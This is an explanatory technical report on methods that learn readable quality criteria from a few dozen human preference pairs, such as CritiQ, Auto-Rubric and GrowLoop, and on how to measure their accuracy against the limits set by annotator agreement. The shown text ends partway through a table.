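# Learning written quality criteria from a few dozen human preference pairs

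## What does it mean to learn a written standard from preference pairs?

Preference pairs are one of the main kinds of data developers use to teach a language model what a good answer looks like. Each pair contains two responses to the same request and records which one a person, called an annotator, judged better. Developers collect many of these comparisons because much of what they want from a model has no answer key. Nobody can mark a condolence letter right or wrong, for example, but most people who read two can say which they would rather send. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models from human feedback, says the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them is that people can pick the better of two answers long before they could produce it themselves. Annotators often answer on a graded scale ("much better", "slightly better", sometimes "about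 the same"), but in practice almost everyone then reduces these ratings to chosen or rejected.

A preference pair records a decision but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to recover the reasons in words. They show a language model some pairs, often only a few dozen, ask it for criteria that would explain the choices, test those criteria on the pairs and keep the ones that work. The result is a short list that anyone can read. Papers call it a rubric, a constitution or a set of principles. This report uses "criteria set" for all of them.

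### Scores and sentences

The standard use of preference pairs is older and involves no words at all. A developer trains a reward model, a neural network that reads a request and a response and returns a single number. The developer then trains the language model to earn high numbers, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Give each item a positive strength p. The chance that a person picks A over B is then A's share of the two strengths, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Neural networks put out numbers that can be negative, so one writes each strength as e^r, where the score r can take any value:

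P(A chosen over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across the pairs. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the influence of the annotator's culture and the interface.

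A criteria set can't compare responses by itself, so a language model, called the judge, applies it. The judge reads the request, both responses and the criteria, then picks the better response. A judge that is asked which response is better without being given criteria is called an unguided judge. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward model and the criteria set as two versions of the same thing, a model of preferences whose parameters can be billions of weights or a page of text. Some methods combine the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like assistants that use remembered facts about them, a language model writes roughly a dozen criteria and a logistic regression learns how much weight to give each one.

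### The problem, stated exactly

The formal version comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Let p_o be the annotators' choices on a collection of pairs, c a criteria set, and p_M(c) the choices that judge M makes on the same pairs with c in its prompt. The task is to find

arg max over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices coincide. In words: of all lists with at most n criteria, find the one whose judge reproduces the most human choices.

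Without the limit n, one could "explain" every pair by writing a separate criterion for each. The formula also depends on the judge M, so the best list for one judge may not be the best for another. Even for one judge, two quite different lists can tie, and Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data.

Training a reward model means following a gradient, which text doesn't have, so a written standard can't be learned the same way. Xie and colleagues start with the same likelihood that a reward model maximises, then simplify the problem in two ways. Their judge returns a verdict instead of a calibrated probability, so they count correct verdicts, and an error on a near-tie counts as much as an error on an obvious case. And because nobody can search all possible texts, they collect candidate criteria from individual pairs and pick a subset.

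In an invented example, one annotator compares pairs of answers to six gardening questions. The proposer, the language model that writes criteria, receives pairs 1 to 4 and writes two criteria: "prefers the answer that states its uncertainty" and "prefers the shorter answer". Pairs 5 and 6 are held out.

| Pair | Annotator chose | "States its uncertainty" favours | "Shorter" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
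| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | B | neither |
| 3 | A | neither | A |
| 4 | B | neither | B |
| 5 (held out) | A | A | A |
| 6 (held out) | B | neither | A |

A criterion's coverage is the share of pairs on which it favours one of the two responses. Its accuracy is the share of those covered pairs on which it favours the response the annotator chose. On pairs 1 to 4, the uncertainty criterion has coverage 2/4 = 50% and accuracy 2/2 = 100%. The length criterion has coverage 3/4 = 75% and accuracy 2/3 = 67%. Both numbers are needed because a criterion that is always right is nearly useless if it applies to only one pair in fifty, and one that applies to every pair is no better than chance if it is right half the time.

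The two criteria need a combining rule to give one decision per pair. One such rule uses the uncertainty criterion wherever it applies and the length criterion everywhere else. It reproduces the human choices on all of the first four pairs, 4/4 = 100%. On the held-out pairs, it gets pair 5 right and pair 6 wrong. Its held-out accuracy, the share of human choices it predicts on pairs that played no part in writing or selecting the criteria, is therefore 1/2 = 50%, though two pairs are far too few to support any conclusion. If a majority vote replaces this rule, pair 1 becomes a tie. Breaking the tie with a coin flip lowers the expected score on the first four pairs to 3.5/4 = 87.5%, even though the wording of the criteria hasn't changed.

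A list of criteria can maximise agreement by fitting chance features of the pairs it was written from, which is overfitting, so researchers measure success on other pairs. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues wrote criteria from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others.

### Why words?

Written criteria are useful partly because people can read them. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes favoured an assertive or grammatical answer over a true one. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same preference, and nobody can see it in the weights. In a set of written criteria, that preference may appear as a line such as "prefers the more assertive answer", which the list's owner can delete before rerunning the judge without retraining. People can also edit a list to suit one user or group.

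The other advantage is that this approach needs few pairs. CritiQ, a system that mines criteria for selecting good training text, works from about thirty. Xie and colleagues learned their criteria from 70, and a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-8B, judging with those criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test set for reward models. A reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% after training on 26 million pairs with 64 processors. The comparison is slightly misleading, because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without the criteria, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points.

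Clifford and colleagues warn that it is easy to read too much into a legible list of principles. The list may include some of the considerations behind the choices but leave open how to weigh them against each other.

### The agreement ceiling

A held-out accuracy of 66% sounds poor. Whether it is poor depends on how far the annotators agree among themselves.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the truth about a pair of responses as p, the share of the annotator population that prefers response B. If p is 0.7, a method that answers B will match a randomly drawn annotator 70% of the time, and no method can do better. The agreement ceiling is the average, over all pairs, of the larger of p and 1 − p. It is the highest accuracy any method could reach against one annotator's choices.

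Nobody observes p directly, and the usual estimates miss in both directions. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics. (These are images, but the arithmetic is the same for text.) The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. The average share siding with the majority is therefore

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

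which Zhu and colleagues take as the ceiling for a single rater. It is too generous, because among five voters there is always some majority. Five people tossing coins would average 0.69 by the same sum. The designers did share some taste, but a method trying to predict a sixth designer should expect a ceiling below 0.741.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, make the opposite mistake by treating agreement between two experts as the ceiling on accuracy. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts looking at the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a practical upper bound and conclude that their best system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But a method can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose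 that on every pair each expert has an 80% chance of choosing the response that most experts favour. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A method that always chooses the favoured response matches a single expert 80% of the time, and matches the majority of three, which Lv and colleagues scored against, about 90% of the time. So 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could plausibly be, and it would be that low only if experts were equally likely to choose either response on every contested pair. There may be a good deal more room above 65.7% than Lv and colleagues suggest.

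The ceiling also varies by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the same experts' agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

Restricting the data to one person doesn't remove the problem, because people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested only on the clear preferences, and reported a headline accuracy of 72.8%. This is defensible, but dropping the hard pairs raises both the score and the highest achievable score, so the result isn't comparable with one from unfiltered data.

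### Predicting, explaining, endorsing

If a method gets close to the ceiling, what has it learned? One might want a criteria set to predict the annotators' choices, to explain those choices by giving the annotators' actual reasons, or to state a standard the annotators would endorse if they read it.

A criterion can predict people's choices well without explaining them or being a standard those people would accept. For example, nurses on a ward might compare pairs of discharge leaflets and consistently choose the one that tells patients which symptoms mean they should come back. Leaflets with that passage tend to be longer, so a proposer that reads thirty pairs might write "prefers the longer leaflet" and be right on 85% of new pairs. That is excellent prediction, but length isn't why the nurses chose those leaflets. If someone padded the worse leaflet with three paragraphs on the history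 of the hospital, the criterion would favour it and the nurses would still reject it. No nurse would agree to adopt "longer is better" as the ward's standard either.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) reports predicting human preferences from surface features alone: word count, sentence and word length, two readability formulas, and the number of list items and headings. The AUC on held-out tasks was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the annotators may like headings, but we can't tell from this result whether they do.

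A criterion can also explain annotators' choices even if they wouldn't endorse it. If annotators choose answers because the answers sound confident, then "prefers the more assertive answer" describes their choices accurately and gives the true reason for them, but most annotators would be embarrassed to see it written down. Conversely, everyone would endorse "prefers the factually correct answer", but it will predict choices badly wherever annotators can't spot the errors.

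The distinction is older than language models. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that whether the inferred reward matches the person's true intentions hardly matters for imitating them, but is crucial for learning what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) suggests that those intentions are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A person who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. The moves are the same either way, and choosing the simpler explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one. Lambert's Lecture 8 collects related arguments from economists. Amartya Sen argued that choice is not the same thing as preference,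 and Albert Hirschman argued that people have preferences about their preferences. Endorsement is a question about this second kind of preference.

Endorsement is also difficult because there may be nothing definite to endorse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotator answers reflect settled preferences, some reflect preferences formed on the spot, and some reflect no opinion at all. They also observe that "helpful" means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three would endorse "prefers the more helpful answer", but each would mean a different standard by it.

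Held-out accuracy tests only whether the written criteria predict the nurses' preferences. Testing whether the criteria explain those preferences takes an experiment, such as padding the leaflet and seeing whether the nurses change their minds. Finding out whether the nurses endorse the criteria requires showing them the list and asking.

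## How do language-model agents propose, test and revise criteria?

The criteria a language model writes after reading preference pairs usually sound sensible but may fit the pairs badly. So researchers have the model apply its draft to annotated examples, show it the cases where it disagreed with people, and ask for a rewrite.

### Draft, select, redraft

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this approach, AutoCalibrate, in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. It uses experts' scores for single texts, such as 1-to-5 ratings of a news summary's fluency, instead of preference pairs. GPT-4 reads between 4 and 12 scored summaries and writes criteria that would explain the scores. Repeating this with different samples gives about 60 drafts for each quality, such as fluency. GPT-4 then scores the summaries using each draft, and AutoCalibrate keeps the drafts whose scores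 best match the experts'. For each of these, GPT-4 sees a few summaries it misjudged using that draft and rewrites the criteria. AutoCalibrate then selects the draft or rewrite whose scores correlate most highly with the experts'.

One of the drafts on fluency required suitable vocabulary, punctuation and tone. After reading some misjudged summaries, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right genre and format, and gave a bulleted list as an example of the wrong format. The correlation with the experts rose from 0.62 to 0.64, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

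Across four qualities of news summaries, the average correlation with expert scores was 0.578 with no criteria, 0.614 with the best drafts and 0.638 after rewriting. More of the gain came from writing many drafts and picking good ones than from revising them. Some of the gain may be overfitting, since Liu and colleagues picked criteria by their correlation with the expert scores and describe no separate test set.

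### CritiQ's loop

While AutoCalibrate revises one block of text once, *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) revises 20 separate criteria over several rounds, each according to its own track record. *CritiQ* aims to select training text, so each pair contains two Python files, two pages of mathematics or two passages that call for logical reasoning. It uses 25 annotated pairs for code and 30 each for maths and logic, with further pairs for testing. GPT-4o proposes the criteria as the "manager agent". Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model, judges the pairs as a set of "worker agents", each applying a single criterion.

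The loop runs as follows.

1. **Starting criteria.** Guo and colleagues had a small model read papers that introduce datasets and extract what their authors counted as quality. This gave a knowledge base of 342 criteria. For a new domain, a model picks out the relevant ones and the judge tries each on the annotated pairs. The most accurate go into the set, up to 20, provided they are right more than half the time. If there are too few, the proposer writes the rest.
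2. **Judging.** The judge compares every pair under every criterion and answers A, B or "none". It should answer "none" if the criterion doesn't apply, if the texts are equally good or if it is unsure.
3. **Sorting.** Each criterion gets an accuracy on the pairs it covers. For code, a criterion stays as it is at 90% or above. At 80% or below it goes, and the proposer writes a replacement, with a record of past failures so that it doesn't suggest them again. Anything in between needs revision. For maths and logic the thresholds are 80% and 70%.
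4. **Revising.** For each wrong verdict, the proposer reads both texts, the annotator's choice and the judge's reasoning, and writes a short critique of the criterion. It then rewrites the criterion in the light of all the critiques.
5. **Checking.** The judge tries the new wording in the next round. It replaces the old wording only if its accuracy is at least as high.
6. **Voting.** After three rounds (five for maths), the most accurate criteria from all rounds form the final set. Each has one vote on a new pair, and the majority decides.

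The check in step 5 is there because text has no gradient to follow, and a rewrite can easily make things worse.

With so few pairs, the thresholds are very close together. If the judge answers on all 25 code pairs, a criterion with 20 correct verdicts is dropped, one with 21 or 22 needs revision, and one with 23 is kept. A couple of careless annotations could change the outcome.

### One criterion, two revisions

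The pairs and counts in this example are invented, but the criterion is modelled on one that Guo and colleagues print, about the comments programmers leave in their code. The first version reads:

> Prefers the file with more explanatory comments.

The judge gives an answer on 20 of the 25 pairs and is right on 17, which is 85%. That falls between the two thresholds, so the three errors go back to the proposer:

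- **Pair 4.** The judge chose a file that opens with a 30-line licence notice. The annotator chose a short sorting function with no comments.
- **Pair 11.** The judge chose a file with a remark such as "add one to i" on every line. The annotator chose a tidy version with clear variable names.
- **Pair 19.** The judge chose a settings file full of notes. The annotator chose a working program.

The proposer's critiques are that a licence notice explains nothing, that repeating a line in English explains nothing either, and that comments are a poor basis for comparing a settings file with a program. It rewrites the criterion:

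> Prefer the file whose comments explain something the code does not make obvious. Ignore licence notices and comments that repeat the code. Answer "none" if either file is too simple to need comments.

In the second round the judge gives an answer on 14 pairs and is right on 12. That is 86%, a little better than before, so the new wording stays. It is still under 90%, so two more errors go back:

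- **Pair 7.** The judge chose a beautifully explained function that was only half written. The annotator chose a finished one.
- **Pair 22.** Both files explained a difficult algorithm. The judge chose the one that took forty lines to do it, and the annotator chose the one that took two.

The proposer adds two sentences:

> If both files explain their difficult parts, prefer the briefer comments. Answer "none" if either file is unfinished.

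In the third round the judge gives an answer on 10 pairs and is right on all of them.

| Version | Pairs with an answer | Right | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 17 | 85% | 80% |
| Second | 14 | 12 | 86% | 56% |
| Third | 10 | 10 | 100% | 40% |

Accuracy rose from 85% to 100%, while the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 17 to 10. Accuracy ignores pairs without an answer, so telling the judge when not to answer is a dependable way to raise it. Something similar happened in the real experiments. Several code criteria reached 100%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the proposer describing more precisely where each criterion applies. For a few criteria in the final sets, the judge gave no answer on more than 60% of pairs. One criterion about algorithm efficiency grew from one short paragraph to several, including a list of four situations in which the judge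 should not use it.

A criterion that abstains on a pair is a smaller problem than it might seem, because 20 criteria vote and the others can still decide the pair. I worry more that each revision tends to add exceptions, and an exception may fit only one pair. Guo and colleagues report that revising a criterion too many times can lead to overfitting, and they prompt the proposer to keep its descriptions concise.

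Other systems change what triggers a revision or which models write it. *CriterAlign* (2026), which studies code preferences, splits a criterion into up to two more specific ones when the judge calls a tie. This pushes coverage up, whereas CritiQ's rule allows it to fall. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives the same misjudged items to several proposers from up to three model families, then pools their suggestions for merging and auditing. This can surface explanations that a single proposer would miss.

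### How much the loop adds

For the test, three annotators judged each pair independently, and Guo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three agreed: 193 for code, 70 for maths and 134 for logic. The table gives held-out accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Code | Maths | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided judge | 82.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| TextGrad | 72.7 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
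| "Educational value" as the only criterion | 85.4 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| CritiQ without knowledge base or revision | 83.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| CritiQ without revision | 86.4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| CritiQ without knowledge base | 87.2 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| CritiQ, complete | 89.3 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| CritiQ's final criteria in one prompt, no vote | 84.2 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 83.5 |

When GPT-4o wrote 20 criteria from a description of the domain, without revision or the knowledge base, the judge's average was the same as with no guidance, and its score on logic was almost five points lower. Adding revision alone raised the average by 7.9 points, adding the knowledge base alone raised it by 7.6, and adding both raised it by 11.4.

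The annotated pairs are used to choose criteria from the knowledge base as well as to revise them, so the results without revision can't be credited to the research literature alone. Revision matters more in some domains than others. On logic, choosing among existing criteria gave 86.0%, and revision added only two points. On maths, revision added 6.6 points, though with 70 test pairs that is a difference of between four and five pairs.

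The "educational value" row uses a ready-made criterion from QuRating, an earlier method for selecting training data. The criterion needs no annotated pairs and comes within four points of CritiQ on code and logic, but on maths it does worse than having no criterion. Anyone using it would still need a few labelled pairs to check whether it works in their domain.

TextGrad is a general method in which a model criticises a prompt and rewrites all of it. Its final prompt for code listed readability, efficiency, adherence to coding standards and maintainability. The judge did nine points worse with these criteria than with no guidance, although most programmers would approve of them.

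Accuracy also depends on how the criteria are combined. With all the final criteria in one prompt and a single overall verdict, it fell from 87.3% to 83.5%. Improving criteria one at a time doesn't guarantee a much better set. When Clifford and colleagues revised principles to raise their individual coverage and accuracy, agreement with the recorded choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

The 87.3% figure may not measure how well the loop uncovers unspoken taste, because the annotators were co-authors of the paper and worked from written guidelines. The guidelines for code told them to mark down configuration files and files containing only comments or imports, and to favour code that teaches beginners, solves an algorithm problem or makes sense without other files. The annotators could add their own preferences, but much of the standard was already written down, and the loop may have been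 reconstructing it. Guo and colleagues don't report how well the judge does when given those guidelines, which would be an obvious comparison.

Keeping only unanimous pairs also raises the score, as leaving out hard pairs generally does. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) later ran CritiQ on four collections of chat preferences, using 1,000 pairs from each. CritiQ's criteria predicted about 70% of choices when a regression weighted them, the best result of six methods. When the criteria were put in a judge's prompt instead, Auto-Rubric, by Xie and colleagues, came first at 68.7%.

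### Using the criteria to choose training data

Making twenty judge calls for each pair is far too slow for sorting billions of words, so Guo and colleagues trained a small, faster reward model on the judge's verdicts. The judge compared 25,000 pairs in each domain under the final criteria, and the texts in each pair were of similar length to reduce the effect of any preference for longer texts. The reward model gives every document a score s, and a document's chance of selection is proportional to e^(s/τ), where a lower τ favours the top scores more strongly.

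The reward model agreed with the annotators on 90.0% of test pairs, more often than the vote used to label its training data. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method extracts people's inner criteria. A simpler explanation is that the judge makes scattered errors on single pairs, many of which average out when a model is trained on 25,000 of its verdicts.

They then continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on text that was either selected this way or drawn at random from the same source. Each run used 10 billion tokens (word pieces) for code and logic, and 3 billion for maths. The table gives average scores on standard tests.

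| Tests | Before | Random text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 38.8 | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Code, stricter marking | 32.4 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Maths | 22.7 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| Logic | 32.7 | 30.1 | 34.4 |

Selected text made the model better at maths and logic, while random text made it slightly worse at both. The largest gain is on code, but it shrinks from 9.7 points to 4.1 when the marking runs more checks on each program. Some of that gain may also come from selecting text that resembles the tests, because the code tests are short programming problems and the annotators were told in the guidelines to favour solutions to algorithm problems.

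The criteria clearly pick out useful text. It is less clear whether the annotated pairs were needed to find it, because the experiment compares the criteria only with random selection. Text chosen by the unguided judge, or by "educational value" alone, might have done nearly as well.

### Revising the test cases too

CritiQ's pairs never change, so if no pair shows a certain kind of failure, revision is unlikely to produce a criterion for it. *GrowLoop* (May 2026) adds a second loop that writes new test conversations. *CoReflect* (January 2026), from Google DeepMind, had already proposed refining criteria and test conversations together.

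GrowLoop aims to judge how human a voice assistant sounds in Amap, a Chinese navigation service. It starts from 50 conversations, each with four possible responses. Three experts scored every response as 0 (fatal), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and GrowLoop uses only conversations where all three agreed on all four scores. The data are ratings, but two responses with different ratings in the same conversation make a preference pair.

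The criteria set has two parts. Six pass-or-fail standards cover matters such as safety and invented personal experiences, and a response that fails any of them gets a 0. Responses that pass all six are scored from 1 to 5 on 18 weighted qualities. A weighted average of at least 3.9 normally earns a 2, and anything lower earns a 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the responses, then an agent looks for the cause of each disagreement with the experts and edits the wording of the criteria. Over ten rounds, agreement on the graded part rose from 65.4% to 86.6%. Final agreement on the two parts together was 86.0%, but it was measured on the same 50 conversations used to develop the criteria, so it is weak evidence of agreement on new ones.

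The paper describes one of these edits in detail. A user keeps brushing the assistant off and finally says they don't want to listen. The assistant replies, "Understood, I'll stop. I'll just keep you company quietly." The experts gave this reply a 1, but the judge gave it a 2 because of a length criterion that awarded 4 out of 5 if the content stayed on topic without obvious redundancy. The new wording awards a 4 only if the user explicitly asked for all of the content. The offer of company was on topic, but the user hadn't asked for it, so the length score fell to 3, the weighted average fell from 4.0 to 3.7, and the verdict changed from 2 to 1.

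To test whether the edit would generalize, the researchers wrote a similar conversation in different words that ends with the assistant saying it will still be there if the user ever wants to talk. The old wording produced the wrong result for this reply and the new wording produced the right one, while still giving full marks to a plain "OK". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit also added a rule that lists "I'm here" as an example of unrequested content, and the test reply contains nearly that phrase.

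The better test uses 178 new conversations from the second loop, which the same experts scored. Keeping only the responses on which all three experts agreed left 355 pairs, some of them ties.

| Method | Accuracy where the experts preferred one response | Exact match, counting ties |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided judge | 42% | 25% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 85% | 58% |
| GrowLoop | 87% | 78% |

The unguided judge did worse than chance, partly because it favored detailed replies. In one conversation, a user who is cooking asks when to turn the heat back on and add the Sichuan peppercorns. The experts preferred a one-sentence reply, but each of the nine rival methods chose the longer reply or called a tie.

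*GrowLoop* presents its 20-point lead over Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues' method, as the main result. Nearly all of that lead comes from ties. GrowLoop can score responses on the experts' three-point scale, which probably helps it reproduce their ties. In picking the better response, its 18 weighted qualities and six standards score two points higher than a list of eight one-line criteria, such as "Select the response that shows genuine care without being performative."

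The 178 new conversations aren't a neutral test either. They are a sample of 500 that agents wrote, using the finished criteria to make sure that all 18 qualities came up. The experts' scores are independent of GrowLoop, but the choice of situations favours criteria that cover those 18 qualities.

A similar problem affects the claim that the conversations sort strong models from weak ones. The researchers took four models with a known order of ability and required the scores to match that order with an average agreement of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average reached 0.713 after five rounds of rewriting. But the loop gave priority to replacing conversations that reversed the expected order, which partly explains why the final set agrees with it.

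In the full design, failures in the new conversations would lead to changes in the criteria. If an existing criterion covers a failure but the judge applies it inconsistently, agents revise the wording by themselves. If no criterion covers it, people have to annotate new examples before the loop can add one. The researchers completed one pass, from 50 conversations to criteria to 500 new conversations, and left using the new failures to change the criteria for later work.

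## How is a long list of candidate criteria cut to a short one?

A proposer that reads preference pairs one at a time soon produces overlapping criteria, such as "is well organised", "has a clear structure" and "is easy to follow". If every criterion gets a vote, these three give clarity three votes. Other criteria apply only to the request they came from.

The simplest policy is to keep every criterion. In *Rubricon* (2026), this worked better than using the best single draft, but selecting criteria worked better still. A model wrote five drafts of the criteria for each task. The best draft had about 21 criteria and a correlation of 0.364 with human-written rubrics. Pooling all five drafts, duplicates included, gave 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402. Adding and removing criteria selectively gave 32 criteria and a correlation of 0.428.

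### One pair at a time

Auto-Rubric, which Xie and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and later revised, chooses its short list mainly for variety. To collect candidates, Qwen3-32B, an open model, reads each pair's request, both responses and the annotator's choice, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The same model then compares the two responses with those criteria in its prompt, without being told which one the annotator chose. If it picks the same one, the criteria go into the candidate pool. If it doesn't, the model is shown the failed criteria and rewrites them, up to ten times.

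On pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human comparisons, the judge agreed with the annotator 86.1% of the time using the first drafts, 92.7% after two rounds of rewriting and 95.8% by the end. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, agreement rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's choices are more consistent than people's. A language model's choices may also be easier for another language model to explain.

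These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the proposer had the answer when it wrote the criteria. A useless criterion, such as "prefers the answer that mentions a colour", can also pass the check if the judge would have picked the right response without it.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a stricter check. In one example, a user asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the candidate criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps before the answer. In the first test, a model edits a good response to break this rule. The edit happens to remove the whole justification, so the original wins and the criterion looks useful. In the second test, the model takes a response with a one-step justification and splits that step in two. The result is no better, so the method rejects the criterion. Auto-Rubric has no equivalent of the second test.

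The proposer may also have had more information than the human choices. In the first version of the paper, the proposer's prompt includes a human expert's critique and an instruction to summarise criteria from it. Some of the value of the 70 pairs may therefore come from reasons people had already written down.

### The coding rate

To compare criteria by meaning, Auto-Rubric turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose every embedding has length 1. The similarity of two criteria is then 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For n criteria with embeddings E, the coding rate is

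C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

EᵀE is a table of the similarities between each pair of criteria, and I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, reduces the table to one number, which is larger when the criteria are less alike. The tolerance ε sets how precisely the embeddings must be recorded. C is roughly the amount of information needed to record each embedding to that precision, which is small for a list full of near-duplicates.

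With ε = 0.5, the factor 1/ε² is 4, and the arithmetic for small sets is short.

| Set of criteria | Calculation | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | ½ ln(1 + 4) | 0.805 |
| The same criterion twice | ½ ln(3 × 3 − 2 × 2) | 0.805 |
| Two criteria with similarity 0.8 | ½ ln(3 × 3 − 1.6 × 1.6) | 0.931 |
| Two unrelated criteria | ½ ln(3 × 3) | 1.099 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one | ½ ln(8.56) | 1.073 |

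A duplicate adds nothing to a single criterion, and it lowers the score of a varied pair because the formula divides by n.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so Auto-Rubric starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever candidate raises the coding rate most. It works through the pairs in batches of ten, and after each batch it selects again from the new candidates and the criteria already on the list. It stops when the gain is below 0.002 twice in a row. On HelpSteer3, this happened after seven batches, or 70 of the 4,626 available pairs, and left about 60 criteria. A model then grouped them under five headings, each with a few more specific tips.

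The formula makes the gains shrink on any list, so a flattening curve is weak evidence that there is nothing left to learn. With ε = 0.5, C can never exceed 2, however many criteria there are and however much they differ. Sixty completely unrelated criteria already score 1.94, and an unrelated sixty-first would add only 0.001. A batch can bring several new criteria, so the shrinking gains don't fully determine when the process stops. They do weaken Xie and colleagues' argument from the early stop that a tiny fraction of the data contains the core of what people prefer.

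The ceiling is low because Auto-Rubric leaves d, the number of entries in each embedding, out of the coding rate formula. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which used the coding rate to train neural networks, multiplies the similarity table by d. With d restored and embeddings of 1,024 entries, the unrelated sixty-first criterion would add about 1.6, and a threshold of 0.002 would hardly ever stop the process while new criteria were still adding ideas.

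### What the steps contribute

Xie and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and tested the resulting criteria with Qwen3-32B as the judge. RM-Bench, like RewardBench2, is a test set for reward models, and the scores are percentages.

| Version | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided judge | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| First drafts, no rewriting | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Rewriting without seeing the failed criteria | 81.98 | 85.79 |
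| Random selection instead of the coding rate | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Plain list, no headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| Five headings, no tips | 80.77 | 87.59 |
| Complete method | 82.27 | 88.11 |

Choosing criteria by coding rate beats choosing them at random by 3.2 points on one test and 1.3 on the other. Random selection still captures about half of the total improvement over the unguided judge. The five headings alone provide more than three quarters of that improvement on both tests. They are only single sentences about accuracy, following instructions, clarity, thoroughness and consistency with the story or context, and someone who had never seen a preference pair could have written most of them.

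The tips in the first version of the paper are much stranger. One is about character motives in the video game *Undertale*, another is to include only canonical students in answers about Hogwarts, and a third is not to invent Sumerian texts. Each seems to come from a single preference pair. In the revised version, the tips under the same headings are general, such as advice to keep characters' behaviour consistent. Qwen3-8B's average score is the same in both versions, so it is hard to tell which wording produced it.

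*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to images, keeps the check on each pair but drops the coding rate. It discards criteria that still fail after several rewrites and asks a model to merge the rest. The merged criteria improved three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points across four sets of human preferences. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.4% as the number of criteria grew from 1 to 20, so cutting a list too far lowers accuracy. There is no direct comparison with the coding rate, but a model can evidently merge criteria into a useful list without it.

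### A varied list can still be wrong

The coding rate depends only on the text of the criteria, not on the annotators' choices. Yu and colleagues wanted this because they needed a measure of variety that would also work on unlabelled data, but it is a serious limitation when selecting criteria. "Mentions a colour" is unlike anything else on the list, so adding it would increase the rate more than adding a better statement of why people value accuracy. The only protection is the earlier check, which tests each criterion on the pair it came from.

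Xie and colleagues also tested each heading by itself on new pairs. The last column shows how much the whole set's accuracy fell when they removed that heading.

| Heading | Coverage (%) | Accuracy on covered pairs (%) | Loss if removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
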